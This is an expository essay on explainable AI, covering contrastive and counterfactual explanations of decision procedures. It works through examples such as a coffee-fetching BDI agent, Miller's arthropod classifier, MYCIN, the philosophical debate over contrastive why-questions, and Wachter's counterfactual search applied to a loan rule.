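# Building decision procedures that can explain why they chose one outcome rather than another

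## Background: decisions, causes and the person who asks why

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how computer systems can give people reasons for what they do. These systems include image classifiers, planners and robots, and a *decision* is any output they produce, such as a label, a diagnosis, a recommended drug or a movement. A *decision procedure* is the series of steps a system follows to get from its information and goals to a decision. People who question a decision seldom want all of those steps. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the literature on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another, often without naming the alternative. Building a procedure that can answer such a question truthfully is an engineering problem with roots in the philosophy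 of explanation, and researchers have only partly solved it.

### An agent that fetches coffee

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, tell of Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the same scenario for a software agent. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a style of programming in which the agent stores what it takes to be true, what it has to achieve and which plans it has committed itself to. These are entries in a program's memory, and nobody need suppose that the agent is thirsty. It has three ways to get coffee:

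| Option | What it needs | Steps | Coffee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Poor | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann in her office | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee | Decent | Free |
| Shop | Money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Good | Expensive |

Within the kitchen option, the agent can use its own card or a colleague's. Winikoff arranges these choices as a tree, with the goal of getting coffee at the top and single actions at the bottom. Where the tree branches into alternatives, the agent finds those whose conditions are met and picks one according to its preferences. Jo, for instance, cares most about coffee quality, then saving money, then distance.

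The *option space* is the set of outcomes or actions available to the system when it decides. For explanation, it is useful to include options that the agent checked and found blocked, such as Ann's office on a day when Ann is out, because someone may well ask about them.

Suppose a staff member sees the agent come back from the kitchen with a cup of the poor coffee and asks why. She is the *explainee*, the person who receives the explanation. The kitchen coffee is the *fact*, the outcome that occurred. If she expected the agent to go to the shop, the shop coffee is the *foil*, the outcome that did not occur and that she compares with the fact. If she asks only "why did you go to the kitchen?", the foil is implicit and might be coffee from the shop, coffee from Ann's office, or no coffee.

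The agent's tree does not include "no coffee at all", and a foil outside the tree needs a different kind of answer. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, the right reply is that the program only classifies arthropods. Comparing spiders with octopuses would not tell the user anything about how the program reached its label.

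### Reasoning, statement and conversation

Researchers use the word *explanation* for three things, and work on one is easily mistaken for work on another. Miller starts from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's remark that explanation is both a process and a product, and splits the process in two. The first process is the reasoning by which a person or program finds the causes of an event and selects a few of them from what may be a very long list. The product is the resulting statement, typically an answer to a why-question. The second process is the conversation that conveys it, in which the explainee may object, ask again, or turn out to have known the answer already.

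A program that prints, in order, every condition the coffee agent checked has found the causes of the agent's decision, but Miller would not call the printout an explanation. He calls it causal attribution, and he thinks this is often the easiest part of explaining a decision, because the underlying model already represents the causes in a formal and accessible way. That is true of the coffee agent but much less true of a large neural network, since nobody has written down the causes of its outputs in a form that a person can look up. The explainee still has to find the two lines of the printout that matter to her, because the printout doesn't mark them.

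Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, by contrast, rely mostly on conversation to explain an agent's action. Two participants hold different views of the beliefs, plans and outside events that drove the action, and each gradually reveals its record of them to the other.

### Reading a process and describing it afterwards

A decision procedure is a *transparent process* if people can read its steps and relate them to the reasons for its output. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes the opposite, a black box, as a system whose workings an observer can trace only through its inputs and outputs. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the paper gives two sources of this opacity: a company may keep its system secret, or the system may be too complex for any human to comprehend. Publishing the code ends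 the secrecy but does not make a complex system easier to comprehend.

Sokol and Flach also report three kinds of transparency, distinguished by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work matters for contrastive questions). A model is decomposable if a person can make sense of each input, parameter and calculation. It is algorithmically transparent if she understands the algorithm's modelling process, and simulatable if she can work through the whole model herself. The coffee tree meets all three conditions. A tree of the same design with ten thousand branches would still be decomposable, but no one could keep all of it in mind. Because people can read a process without understanding it, Sokol and Flach reserve the word *explainability* for what leads to understanding. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues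 (2020) similarly warn that being symbolic hardly makes modern systems that reason with symbols and rules explainable.

Many explanation tools add a second program that uses only the inputs and outputs of a black-box model to describe its behaviour afterwards. Developers like these tools because they work with almost any model. But nothing requires the description to match the steps the model went through, so it may misrepresent the model, as Sokol and Flach point out.

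This can happen with the coffee agent. Suppose Ann turns her office light on when she arrives and off when she leaves. A second program, working from a month of records, might produce the description "the agent goes to Ann's office when the light is on", which fits every day of the month. But the condition in the agent's tree is that Ann is in her office, and the records cannot show whether the light affects the agent's choice. To find out, someone would have to switch the light on or off regardless of whether Ann is in, and see what the agent does.

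### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* makes this kind of test exact. It is a set of variables with equations that specify how their values depend on one another. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) traces the idea to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. The equations have a direction. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) explains that the effect is on the left, its causes are on the right, and the equals sign means "determined by". Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, and those whose values come from the equations are endogenous.

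For the coffee agent three variables will do, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: Ann is in her office (exogenous).
- L: the light in her office is on.
- O: the agent gets its coffee from her office.

To keep the equations short, assume that the agent has a staff card but no money and prefers Ann's coffee to the kitchen's, so that it goes to her office whenever it finds the condition met. There are then two models worth comparing. If the agent checks for Ann herself, the equations are

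L = A, O = A.

If the agent has only a light sensor and treats a lit office as an occupied one, they are

L = A, O = L.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value. The other equations stay the same and determine the rest. The table gives the result for both models.

| Situation | A | L | O if the agent checks for Ann | O if the agent checks the light |
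|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, Ann in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary day, Ann out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann out, someone switches the light on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann in, someone switches the light off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Flicking the switch once tells the two models apart. A longer record of ordinary days would not help, because the models agree on those days. Interventions also show the direction of the equations. Carrying the agent to Ann's office sets O to 1, but it does not bring Ann back or turn on her light.

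Interventions are easier with a computer program than in medicine or economics, because one can run the program again on a changed input and see what comes out. Changing a value halfway through the computation also requires access to the program's internal state and some idea of what the value stands for.

Models of this kind can also be used to define what caused a particular event. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives three conditions, which Miller states informally. First, the cause and the event must both have occurred. Second, the event would not have occurred if the cause had been otherwise. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. On a day when Ann is in and the agent, which checks for Ann herself, goes to her office, Ann's presence meets all three conditions. The office light being on fails the second, because the agent would have gone there even if the light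 had been off.

Backup options make the second condition harder to apply. Suppose that the agent gets into the kitchen with its own staff card while a colleague stands by with another. The agent would still get its coffee without its own card, so by the simple test that card was not a cause of anything, which is clearly wrong. Halpern and Pearl's full condition is longer than Miller's summary because it handles such cases by allowing some other variables to be held fixed during the test, here the fact that nobody used the colleague's card. Such cases are common in a decision procedure with a large option space, because it has backups nearly everywhere.

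The modeller's choice of variables matters too. Halpern and Hitchcock's paper is mostly about what makes a model appropriate. A modeller who omitted Ann from the list above would have only the light and the coffee, and would find that the light explained the coffee perfectly on every ordinary day.

### What an answer has to do

An answer to "why this rather than that?" must address the foil (the alternative the person asked about), be true of the process that made the decision, and tell the person asking something they don't already know. An answer can meet any two of these requirements and still fail the third. Miller's arthropod program illustrates this. In his simplified table, a spider has eight legs and a beetle has six, and neither has a stinger. A user asks why the program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle.

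"Because it has no stinger" may be true of an animal, but it doesn't explain why the animal was not classified as a beetle, since beetles have no stinger either. The answer has to cite a difference between the two cases, a requirement that Peter Lipton made precise in his difference condition.

"Because it has eight legs" does separate them. But suppose the program actually responded to a web in the background of the picture. The answer would then misdescribe the program's decision, even though it is correct about spiders. It might still serve as a justification, which in Miller's usage shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to win a person's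 trust. Requiring explanations to be true rules this out. A practical reason for the requirement is that a person who relies on the false account will wrongly predict what the program does when a picture shows a spider without a web.

Finally, an entomologist knows how many legs a spider has, but she may not know that the program found eight legs in a blurred picture where she had counted six. In Miller's imagined dialogue, the user asks about this discrepancy, and the program highlights the legs it counted.

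### MYCIN

Designers of expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, took up such questions in the 1970s. MYCIN advised physicians on which organism was the likely cause of an infection and which drugs to give. One of its rules was, in effect, that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the program could turn these rules into English and how it kept a history of each consultation, with every goal, the rules it had tried and why any of them failed. A physician could ask, for example, why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program would name the one rule that could have led to streptococcus and, on request, the clause that had made the rule fail. That clause required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

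The process was only partly transparent. The explanation routines read the medical rules themselves, but not the code of the rule interpreter, which determined which rule to try and when. The programmers had built their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines, so a change to the interpreter could have made the explanations wrong without anyone noticing.

The choice of drugs was harder to explain. Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, recalls that his group had patched the original code so often that its logic was too confusing to explain easily, so they started over. The new program ranked the drugs for each organism, proposed combinations in a fixed order of preference, tested each proposal and recorded where any drug was eliminated. When asked why it had not suggested penicillin for a staphylococcus, the program answered that the organism was not definitely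 sensitive to penicillin but was definitely sensitive to other available drugs.

Physicians could also name both drugs and ask why the program had prescribed chloramphenicol instead of penicillin. The program gave the reason against penicillin and offered the reasons for chloramphenicol as a separate step, so the physician had to put the two accounts together. Miller criticizes most later work for the same problem, because it answers a contrastive question with two complete explanations instead of the difference between them. Clancey's program did better with whole prescriptions. It compared the physician's regimen with its own by the number of first-, second- and third-choice drugs in each, so it could show directly where the physician's was worse.

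Fitting the answer to the person came later. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, which presents a prototype that followed the work on MYCIN, calls for systems that can tailor explanations to their users' needs and characteristics. Users often left even the foil out of their questions. Clancey found that physicians tended to type short questions such as "Why ampicillin?", and he listed as an unsolved problem how a program could help them say what they meant.

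## Contrastive explanation: why this rather than that

A physician who types "Why ampicillin?" may want to know why the program chose ampicillin over penicillin, or why it recommended a drug at all. These questions have different answers, and if the program answers the wrong one, its reply will be true but won't help her. Philosophers studied such contrasts throughout the 1980s, and Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, turned their results into a definition that a program can in principle apply.

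### The bank robber, the barn and the invitation

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued in 1981 that explanations are relative to a contrast. In his example, a journalist supposedly asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, petrol stations. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, and the reply doesn't explain that, since people who don't rob banks also know the money is there. Garfinkel concluded that what one explains is a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it".

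Bas van Fraassen had made much the same case a year earlier. In his analysis, a why-question has a topic, P, and a contrast class, X, which contains P and its rivals. The person asking assumes that P is true and the other members of X are false, and an answer must be both true and relevant. A decision procedure's option space is a natural contrast class, although a questioner typically has only one or two of its members in mind. Under this analysis, a question that rests on a false assumption deserves no direct answer. If someone asks why the coffee agent went to the shop rather than the kitchen when it actually went to the kitchen, the program should correct her instead of looking for a cause.

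Van Fraassen treated relevance as a relation between the answer and the question. Later in the 1980s, Germund Hesslow offered a test for relevance. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and the absence of sprinklers, but most people would accept the cigarette as the explanation. Hesslow compares the barn with a reference class of other barns. A condition explains why this barn burned if the other barns would also have burned under that condition, and this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the test because the other barns also contain oxygen and did not burn. The cigarette passes, but if the reference class consists of barns with damp hay where smokers had also dropped cigarettes, the cigarette fails and the dryness of the hay passes.

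David Lewis proposed a different rule in 1986. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite an event in the causal history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. Lewis's own example is that he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash University invited him. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, grants that this rule gets much right. For instance, it correctly excludes friendship as the explanation, because Lewis had good friends in both Melbourne and Oxford.

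If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. But Lewis's rule would still accept it, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton points out that the rule becomes too strict if it considers invitations in general instead of this particular letter. If Lewis only goes where someone invites him, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the rule would reject the Monash invitation even when only Monash had sent one.

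Lipton's remedy, the *difference condition*, is to explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the actual history of not-Q. The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice if and only if Oxford sent none. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one circumstance that differs.

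### How a change of foil spoils a good answer

In an example from Miller's survey, someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and hears "Because she was hot." This is a good answer if the foil is that Elizabeth leaves the door closed, since she would presumably have done so had she been comfortable. It is a bad answer if the foil is that she turns on the air conditioning, because being hot is just as good a reason to do that and so cannot explain why she opened the door instead. The answer also fails if the questioner expected Michael to open the door, unless Michael was cooler than Elizabeth. Only the foil differs between these cases, while the wording of the question and the events stay the same.

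The example of Elizabeth and the closed door also exposes a gap in the difference condition. Smith contracted paresis, a paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. We can compare their medical histories and find that Jones's lacks the corresponding event. Elizabeth's case involves only one afternoon, and there is no second history in which she was comfortable and left the door alone. Lipton saw this difficulty and gave the example of a thermometer. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with.

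He listed further gaps. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he did not go to Oxford, so one needs a principle for deciding which absence "corresponds" to which cause. It is also unclear what to cite when there are several differences, as there nearly always are. A program needs a rule for settling such matters, which people can usually settle by common sense.

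### Temple's objection

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions need no special theory at all. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who asks "Why P rather than Q?" takes for granted that P is true and that Q is false.
2. She is not asking why P and Q exclude each other.
3. What remains for her to ask about is the fact that P happened and Q did not.
4. "P happened and Q did not" is an ordinary statement, and one can ask why it is true just as one can with any other statement.

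Conclusion: "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", and a theory that handles plain why-questions will handle this one too.

If P and Q cannot both happen, the task looks easier still. One explains P, observes that P ruled out Q, and stops.

Lipton has several replies. The shortcut of explaining P and letting it rule out Q fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. Even where the outcomes do exclude each other, the shortcut gives the wrong results. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams run unusually well but Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. If explaining Johnson's victory were enough, the same explanation would work for both contrasts. Lipton also argues that Temple's reading requires too much. To explain why a barn burned *and*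 did not stay standing, one would have to give the complete causes of the fire, including oxygen, and nobody who asks the contrastive question wants them.

This last reply seems the weakest of the three. People rarely expect complete causes in answer to a plain why-question either, so Temple could also accept partial answers to his version. The race is a much harder case for him. Johnson's victory excludes both Christie's and Williams's, so "Johnson won and Christie did not" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "Johnson won and Williams did not". If a contrastive question were only a request to explain why such a conjunction is true, the two questions would have the same good answers, but they don't. Temple is right about what the questioner takes for granted, but wrong to infer that questions with the same presuppositions must have the same answers.

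He might fall back on the view that altitude is part of the explanation of Johnson's victory whoever the rival is, and that mentioning a rival only indicates which part the listener would find helpful. The examples may not refute this view, and it would preserve the claim about meaning. But a program would still need the foil as an input to find the helpful part, so the view would not save a programmer any work.

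Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation has a foil. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes one camp that thinks all scientific explanations are contrastive, another that thinks none genuinely are, and a compatibilist view that the dispute is only about language. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber take a middle position on everyday questions. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and plain ones when they want an unbroken causal chain that shows how a fact fits into the world. Lipton warns against reading a bare "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", because the answer would again have to list all the causes of P. A program that receives a question without a foil would therefore do better to ask for one, or to show its record of the whole decision, than to assume "not-P".

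### Foils that never happened and surrogates that did

When someone asks why an image classifier labelled a picture a bee rather than a fly, the fly label is hypothetical, because the classifier gave one output and could not have given both. When someone asks why it labelled this picture a bee but yesterday's picture a fly, both outputs occurred. Following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, Miller treats these as different kinds of question. In the first version of his paper he called the first kind, about a hypothetical foil, an *alternative* question and the second, about an actual surrogate, a *congruent* question. In the published version he renames them *counterfactual* and *bi-factual*, and phrases the first as "Why P rather than Q?" and the second as "Why P but Q?".

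Bi-factual questions come up naturally when people work with a system over time. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using a diagnostic program in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar complaints but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Comparing such patients shows which differences affected the program's diagnoses. Miller knew of no computational work that addressed this kind of question. The two outcomes in such a question need not differ, since a person may reasonably ask why two very different patients received the same diagnosis.

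The two situations may also involve different versions of the program. Suppose a technician replaces the coffee agent's check for Ann with the light sensor. If Ann is out and her light is on, the agent now goes to her office, where the old version would have gone to the kitchen. The state of the building is the same in both cases, so the explanation has to cite the new rule. Miller generalizes his definition to cover such cases by letting the difference include equations as well as values.

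Lipton thought that a comparison between two actual cases often stands in for a hypothetical one. On his account, someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill usually wants to know what would have been different about Smith had he stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so people look for a similar patient to compare him with. With software, people can often compare a case with itself under different conditions. They then don't need a second case, though the person asking for the explanation may still prefer one because she remembers it.

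### Actual causes and contrastive causes

Miller builds his definition on Halpern and Pearl's account of an actual cause, using a simplified form that Halpern published in 2015. A *situation* (M, u) consists of a structural causal model M and a setting u of its exogenous variables. An *event* gives a variable a value, for example "legs = 6". A list of such events, written X = x, is an actual cause of P in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

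- AC1: X = x and P are both true in (M, u).
- AC2: There are other values x′ for the variables in X, and a (possibly empty) set of variables W, such that P becomes false if one sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

The set W accounts for backups, such as the colleague's staff card. AC3 allows a cause to include more than one event, which Miller illustrates by extending his arthropod program to check labels that people have attached to the pictures. The check fails only if the program and the person both name an animal and the names differ. Suppose a picture shows a spider with seven legs and has no label. No animal in the program's table has seven legs, so the program outputs "unknown" and the check passes. If the spider had eight legs, the check would still pass because there would be no label to conflict with the program's answer.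 If the picture had a label but the spider still had seven legs, the check would pass because the program would still output "unknown". The check could fail only if both facts changed, so one cause of the pass is the pair, seven legs and no label. Miller calls any part of an actual cause, such as the seven legs on their own, a *partial cause*.

A contrastive cause is a pair of lists over the same variables, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The left side describes what was the case and the right side what the foil would have needed. The pair is a contrastive cause of P rather than Q in (M, u) if it meets five conditions:

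- CC1: X = x is a partial cause of P in (M, u).
- CC2: Q is false in (M, u).
- CC3: Some intervention on M produces a hypothetical situation in which X = y is a partial cause of Q.
- CC4: The two lists have no event in common, so every variable in X has different values on the two sides.
- CC5: X is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions.

CC4 is the difference condition. The other conditions settle, largely by stipulation, the matters that Lipton left open. Events correspond if they give different values to the same variable. When the actual world contains no second history, as with Elizabeth and the closed door, an intervention on the model supplies one. A missing event counts only if it would have helped to cause the foil, which rules out the invitation that Cambridge never sent. If there are several differences, they all count. CC3 is simpler for a bi-factual question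 because X = y must be a partial cause of the surrogate in the situation where the surrogate actually occurred, so there is no hypothetical situation to find.

### Bee rather than fly

Miller's arthropod program recognises four animals by five features, and outputs "unknown" for any combination that does not appear in its table.

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
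| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose that the program labels a picture a bee and a user asks why it did not label it a fly. Each of the five features is an actual cause of the label "bee", because altering any one of them produces a combination that is not in the table. All five therefore pass CC1. In a hypothetical situation where the picture shows a fly, the fly's five features are causes of the label "fly" in the same way, so CC3 removes none of them. CC4 then removes the legs, the number of eyes and the compound eyes, which are the same for both animals. That leaves two contrastive causes:

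⟨stinger = yes, stinger = no⟩ and ⟨wings = 4, wings = 2⟩.

The picture was not classified as a fly because it shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. One can test this explanation by changing the two features separately and then together, while keeping the six legs and five compound eyes fixed.

| Stinger | Wings | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | Bee |
| No | 4 | Unknown |
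| Yes | 2 | Unknown |
| No | 2 | Fly |

Neither change produces the foil by itself. The definition still gives two separate pairs, because the stinger alone is enough to account for the label "bee" and AC3 does not allow a cause to contain more than it needs. Miller drops AC3 in a variant he calls a sufficient contrastive cause, which merges the two pairs into one. He remarks that someone who knew only the number of wings could still give a perfectly satisfactory answer, "because it has four wings instead of two". That seems right as a reply to the why-question, but it would mislead a user who wanted to get the label "fly", because removing two of the wings would give "unknown".

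Miller proves a theorem meant to guarantee that all the cited differences together bring about the foil. The theorem excludes contrastive causes that would give one variable two values at once, but as stated it seems to need a further restriction. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Both switches are down, and someone asks why the light is off rather than on. Raising either switch alone would turn it on, so both switches pass all five conditions, but raising them together leaves the light off. The theorem holds in the arthropod example because only one combination of features yields "fly". Where the foil can come about in several ways, the cited differences should all come from the same hypothetical situation. As a precaution, the program could run again with those changes before giving its answer.

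Checking one of Miller's own examples in the same way reveals a slip. To the question "why did the check pass rather than fail?" for the unlabelled spider with seven legs, he answers that failure would have required eight legs and the label "spider". But with eight legs the program would output "spider", the two names would agree, and the check would pass. For the check to fail, the label has to name some other animal, such as a beetle.

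How much the contrast shortens an answer depends on the pair. A beetle and a fly differ only in the number of eyes, so one difference is enough. A spider and a bee differ in all five features, so the contrastive answer is as long as the complete one. A spider and a beetle differ in four, although the program's reply in the dialogue Miller imagines in his survey includes only the legs. People would probably prefer the short reply, since Miller also finds that they expect one or two causes and hardly ever a full list. But CC5 requires every difference, so choosing among them is a further step that the definition doesn't cover.

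### What McAreavey and Liu change

Miller defines a contrastive *explanation* as a contrastive cause that also tells the explainee something new, given the situations she considers possible. He based this definition on Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation, which Halpern has since replaced. In *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, McAreavey and Liu (2023) show that the 2005 definition has faults that carry over to contrastive explanations and may become worse there.

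Their main example is a forest fire. Lightning is enough to start it, but a dropped match is enough only if someone has also spilled benzine. An investigator knows that lightning struck. She does not know whether anyone dropped a match, but she knows that if anyone did, there was benzine on the ground. The obvious explanation of the fire is the lightning, but the 2005 definition does not count it as one. The definition requires an explanation to contain an entire actual cause in every situation that the investigator considers possible and in which the explanation is true. In one of those situations there is a match and benzine, and the forest would have burned without the lightning. The lightning therefore has to be combined with other facts to meet the definition, and the resulting explanations include "lightning and no match" and "lightning and a match".

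Suppose she asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. Miller's definition uses parts of explanations, so the superfluous "no match" can appear without the lightning. One resulting answer is that there was a fire because nobody dropped a match, and that there would have been no fire if someone had. McAreavey and Liu call this "seemingly nonsensical", which seems right.

They propose two replacements. One uses Halpern's revised definition, under which an explanation need only share an event with an actual cause, but must also be sufficient for the outcome in every situation the explainee considers possible. For the forest fire, this gives "lightning rather than no lightning", as one would hope, and also "a match rather than no match".

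The match is a slightly odd explanation on its own, since it needs benzine to start the fire. Halpern's revised definition allows it because the investigator could work out that there was benzine. The philosopher Borner objects that people don't draw every inference open to them, and that such explanations leave them with riddles to solve. McAreavey and Liu base their other replacement on Borner's definition, under which an explanation may leave out part of a sufficient cause only if the explainee is already certain of that part. It returns the benzine as well as the match as potential contrastive explanations, and the lightning as an actual one.

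Conditions CC1 to CC5 stay the same throughout. Only the underlying account of plain explanation changes, and McAreavey and Liu show that it can be replaced. Their general recipe takes a partial explanation of the fact, takes a partial explanation of the foil in some hypothetical situation, and keeps as many variables as possible on which the two disagree. They prove that Miller's definition and both replacements are each equivalent to this recipe with the corresponding account of plain explanation put in. The proofs need one assumption that Miller left implicit: the fact and the foil are never both true in any situation that the explainee considers possible.

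The result partly supports Temple. A contrastive explanation consists of material from two plain ones, and adding a foil will not improve a poor account of plain explanation. But his reading leaves out the comparison, which removes everything that the fact and the foil have in common.

### What a designer has to supply

Miller's definition assumes that the explainer knows the complete causal model. For a decision procedure, this must be a model of the program, but it need not be a model of the world. An animal's genes make it a spider and also give it eight legs, but the leg count is what causes Miller's program to output "spider", so the equations must represent that relation.

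The coffee agent meets the requirement easily. Suppose it has a staff card but no money, Ann is out, and it goes to the kitchen. It would have preferred the shop or, failing that, Ann's office. If someone asks why it went to the kitchen rather than the shop, the contrastive cause is ⟨money = no, money = yes⟩. If they ask why it didn't go to Ann's office, the cause is ⟨Ann in = no, Ann in = yes⟩. The staff card is a cause of the visit to the kitchen, but it appears in neither answer because it makes no difference to whether the agent can get coffee from the shop or from Ann.

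These answers are only as accurate as the equations. If the agent uses a light sensor but the designer has written down that it checks for Ann, then on a day when Ann is at her desk with the light off, the definition will wrongly identify her absence as the reason for the agent's choice.

A neural network that labels photographs also has a causal model in a thin sense, since it maps pixel values to a label. Miller allows a direct mapping from features to outputs, so the definition applies, but the contrastive cause would be a list of perhaps thousands of brightness values. An answer about wings and stingers requires a model in which they are variables. A designer can build the program to detect them before it chooses a label, or try to find out whether an existing network represents anything like them, which is considerably harder. Even when the equations are known, there may be too many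 combinations of values to try each time someone asks a question. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, so the designer has to use the structure of the procedure to narrow the search.

The definition also requires the foil to be possible in the model. If no intervention makes Q true, nothing can satisfy CC3, so there is no contrastive cause to report. Miller thinks this is correct, and that the right reply is that the foil is impossible, as with the octopus. Checking that the foil is on the list of outputs is not enough to show that it is possible, because some setting of the variables must also lead to it. For a planner, proving that no plan reaches the foil can take substantial computation.

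## Counterfactual explanation: what would have had to be different

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for another outcome to follow. Someone who was refused a loan may care less about the lender's reasons than about what would have got her the money. A setting of the variables that leads to the foil can provide this kind of explanation. For the coffee agent when Ann is out, one example is "if Ann had been in her office, the agent would have gone there instead of to the kitchen".

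### Closest possible worlds

To judge whether that statement is true, we have to imagine Ann in her office and decide what else to imagine. If the agent also had money, it would go to the shop, but nobody would think this refutes the statement, which isn't about money.

David Lewis turned this common-sense restriction into a theory in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Roughly, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when C is true in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A is true. Similarity is a matter of judgement, and philosophers have never agreed on how to measure it. A structural causal model replaces this judgement with a procedure that keeps the exogenous variables at their actual values, except where the supposition changes them, and intervenes to make A true.

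Lewis's theory starts with a change and works out its result, but a disappointed applicant needs to find a change that would produce the result she wants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for that change. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system gave its output because certain variables had certain values, and would have given a different output if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the output.

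### A loan rule with three outcomes

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with the rule

score = income + 5 × years in current job − debt,

with money in thousands. It approves a score of 50 or more, refers a score from 45 up to 50 to a member of staff, and refuses anything lower. An applicant with an income of 40, two years in her job and a debt of 10 scores 40 + 10 − 10 = 40, so the lender refuses her. Each row of the table changes one of the three inputs.

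| Input changed | Actual value | Needed for referral | Needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Debt | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A combination of changes can also work, since an income of 45 with a debt of 5 also scores 50. All of these counterfactuals are true, so the lender needs a criterion other than truth to choose which one to give her.

### Searching for the nearest input

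Wachter and colleagues choose by distance. Their method looks for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The terms are as follows.

- x is the actual input, here (40, 2, 10).
- f is the trained model. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.
- y′ is the output that the person wants, here a score of 50. The squared difference is zero when x′ reaches it and grows quickly as x′ falls short.
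- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the altered input.
- λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close.

The program solves for x′ with one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats this from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck on a solution that is only the best among those nearby. The other solutions it finds can serve as additional explanations.

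The distance must put thousands of euros and years on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the typical gap between people's values and the median value in the data. Suppose it is 8 for income, 4 for years in the job and 5 for debt. The distance to approval is then 10/8 = 1.25 if only income changes, 2/4 = 0.5 if only years in the job change, and 10/5 = 2 if only debt changes, so the nearest counterfactual is four years in the job.

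With λ = 0.01, the search stops at three and a half years and a score of 47.5, because moving closer to 50 would increase the distance by more than it would reduce the penalty for missing 50. With λ = 1, the search reaches 49.975. This is still not an approval, so the lender would have to check the result against the real threshold before passing it on.

Now suppose that the lender's other customers change jobs often, and the deviation for years is 1 instead of 4. Two more years in the job now count as a distance of 2, and the nearest answer becomes an income of 50, although neither the applicant nor the rule has changed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies the easily overlooked assumption that the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. The variation in other people's employment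 is weak evidence of whether this applicant would find it easier to wait two years or to earn more.

The choice of distance strongly affected the results of Wachter and colleagues' own experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. They then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With their recommended distance, it changed only the test scores and, for the two black students in the table, their race.

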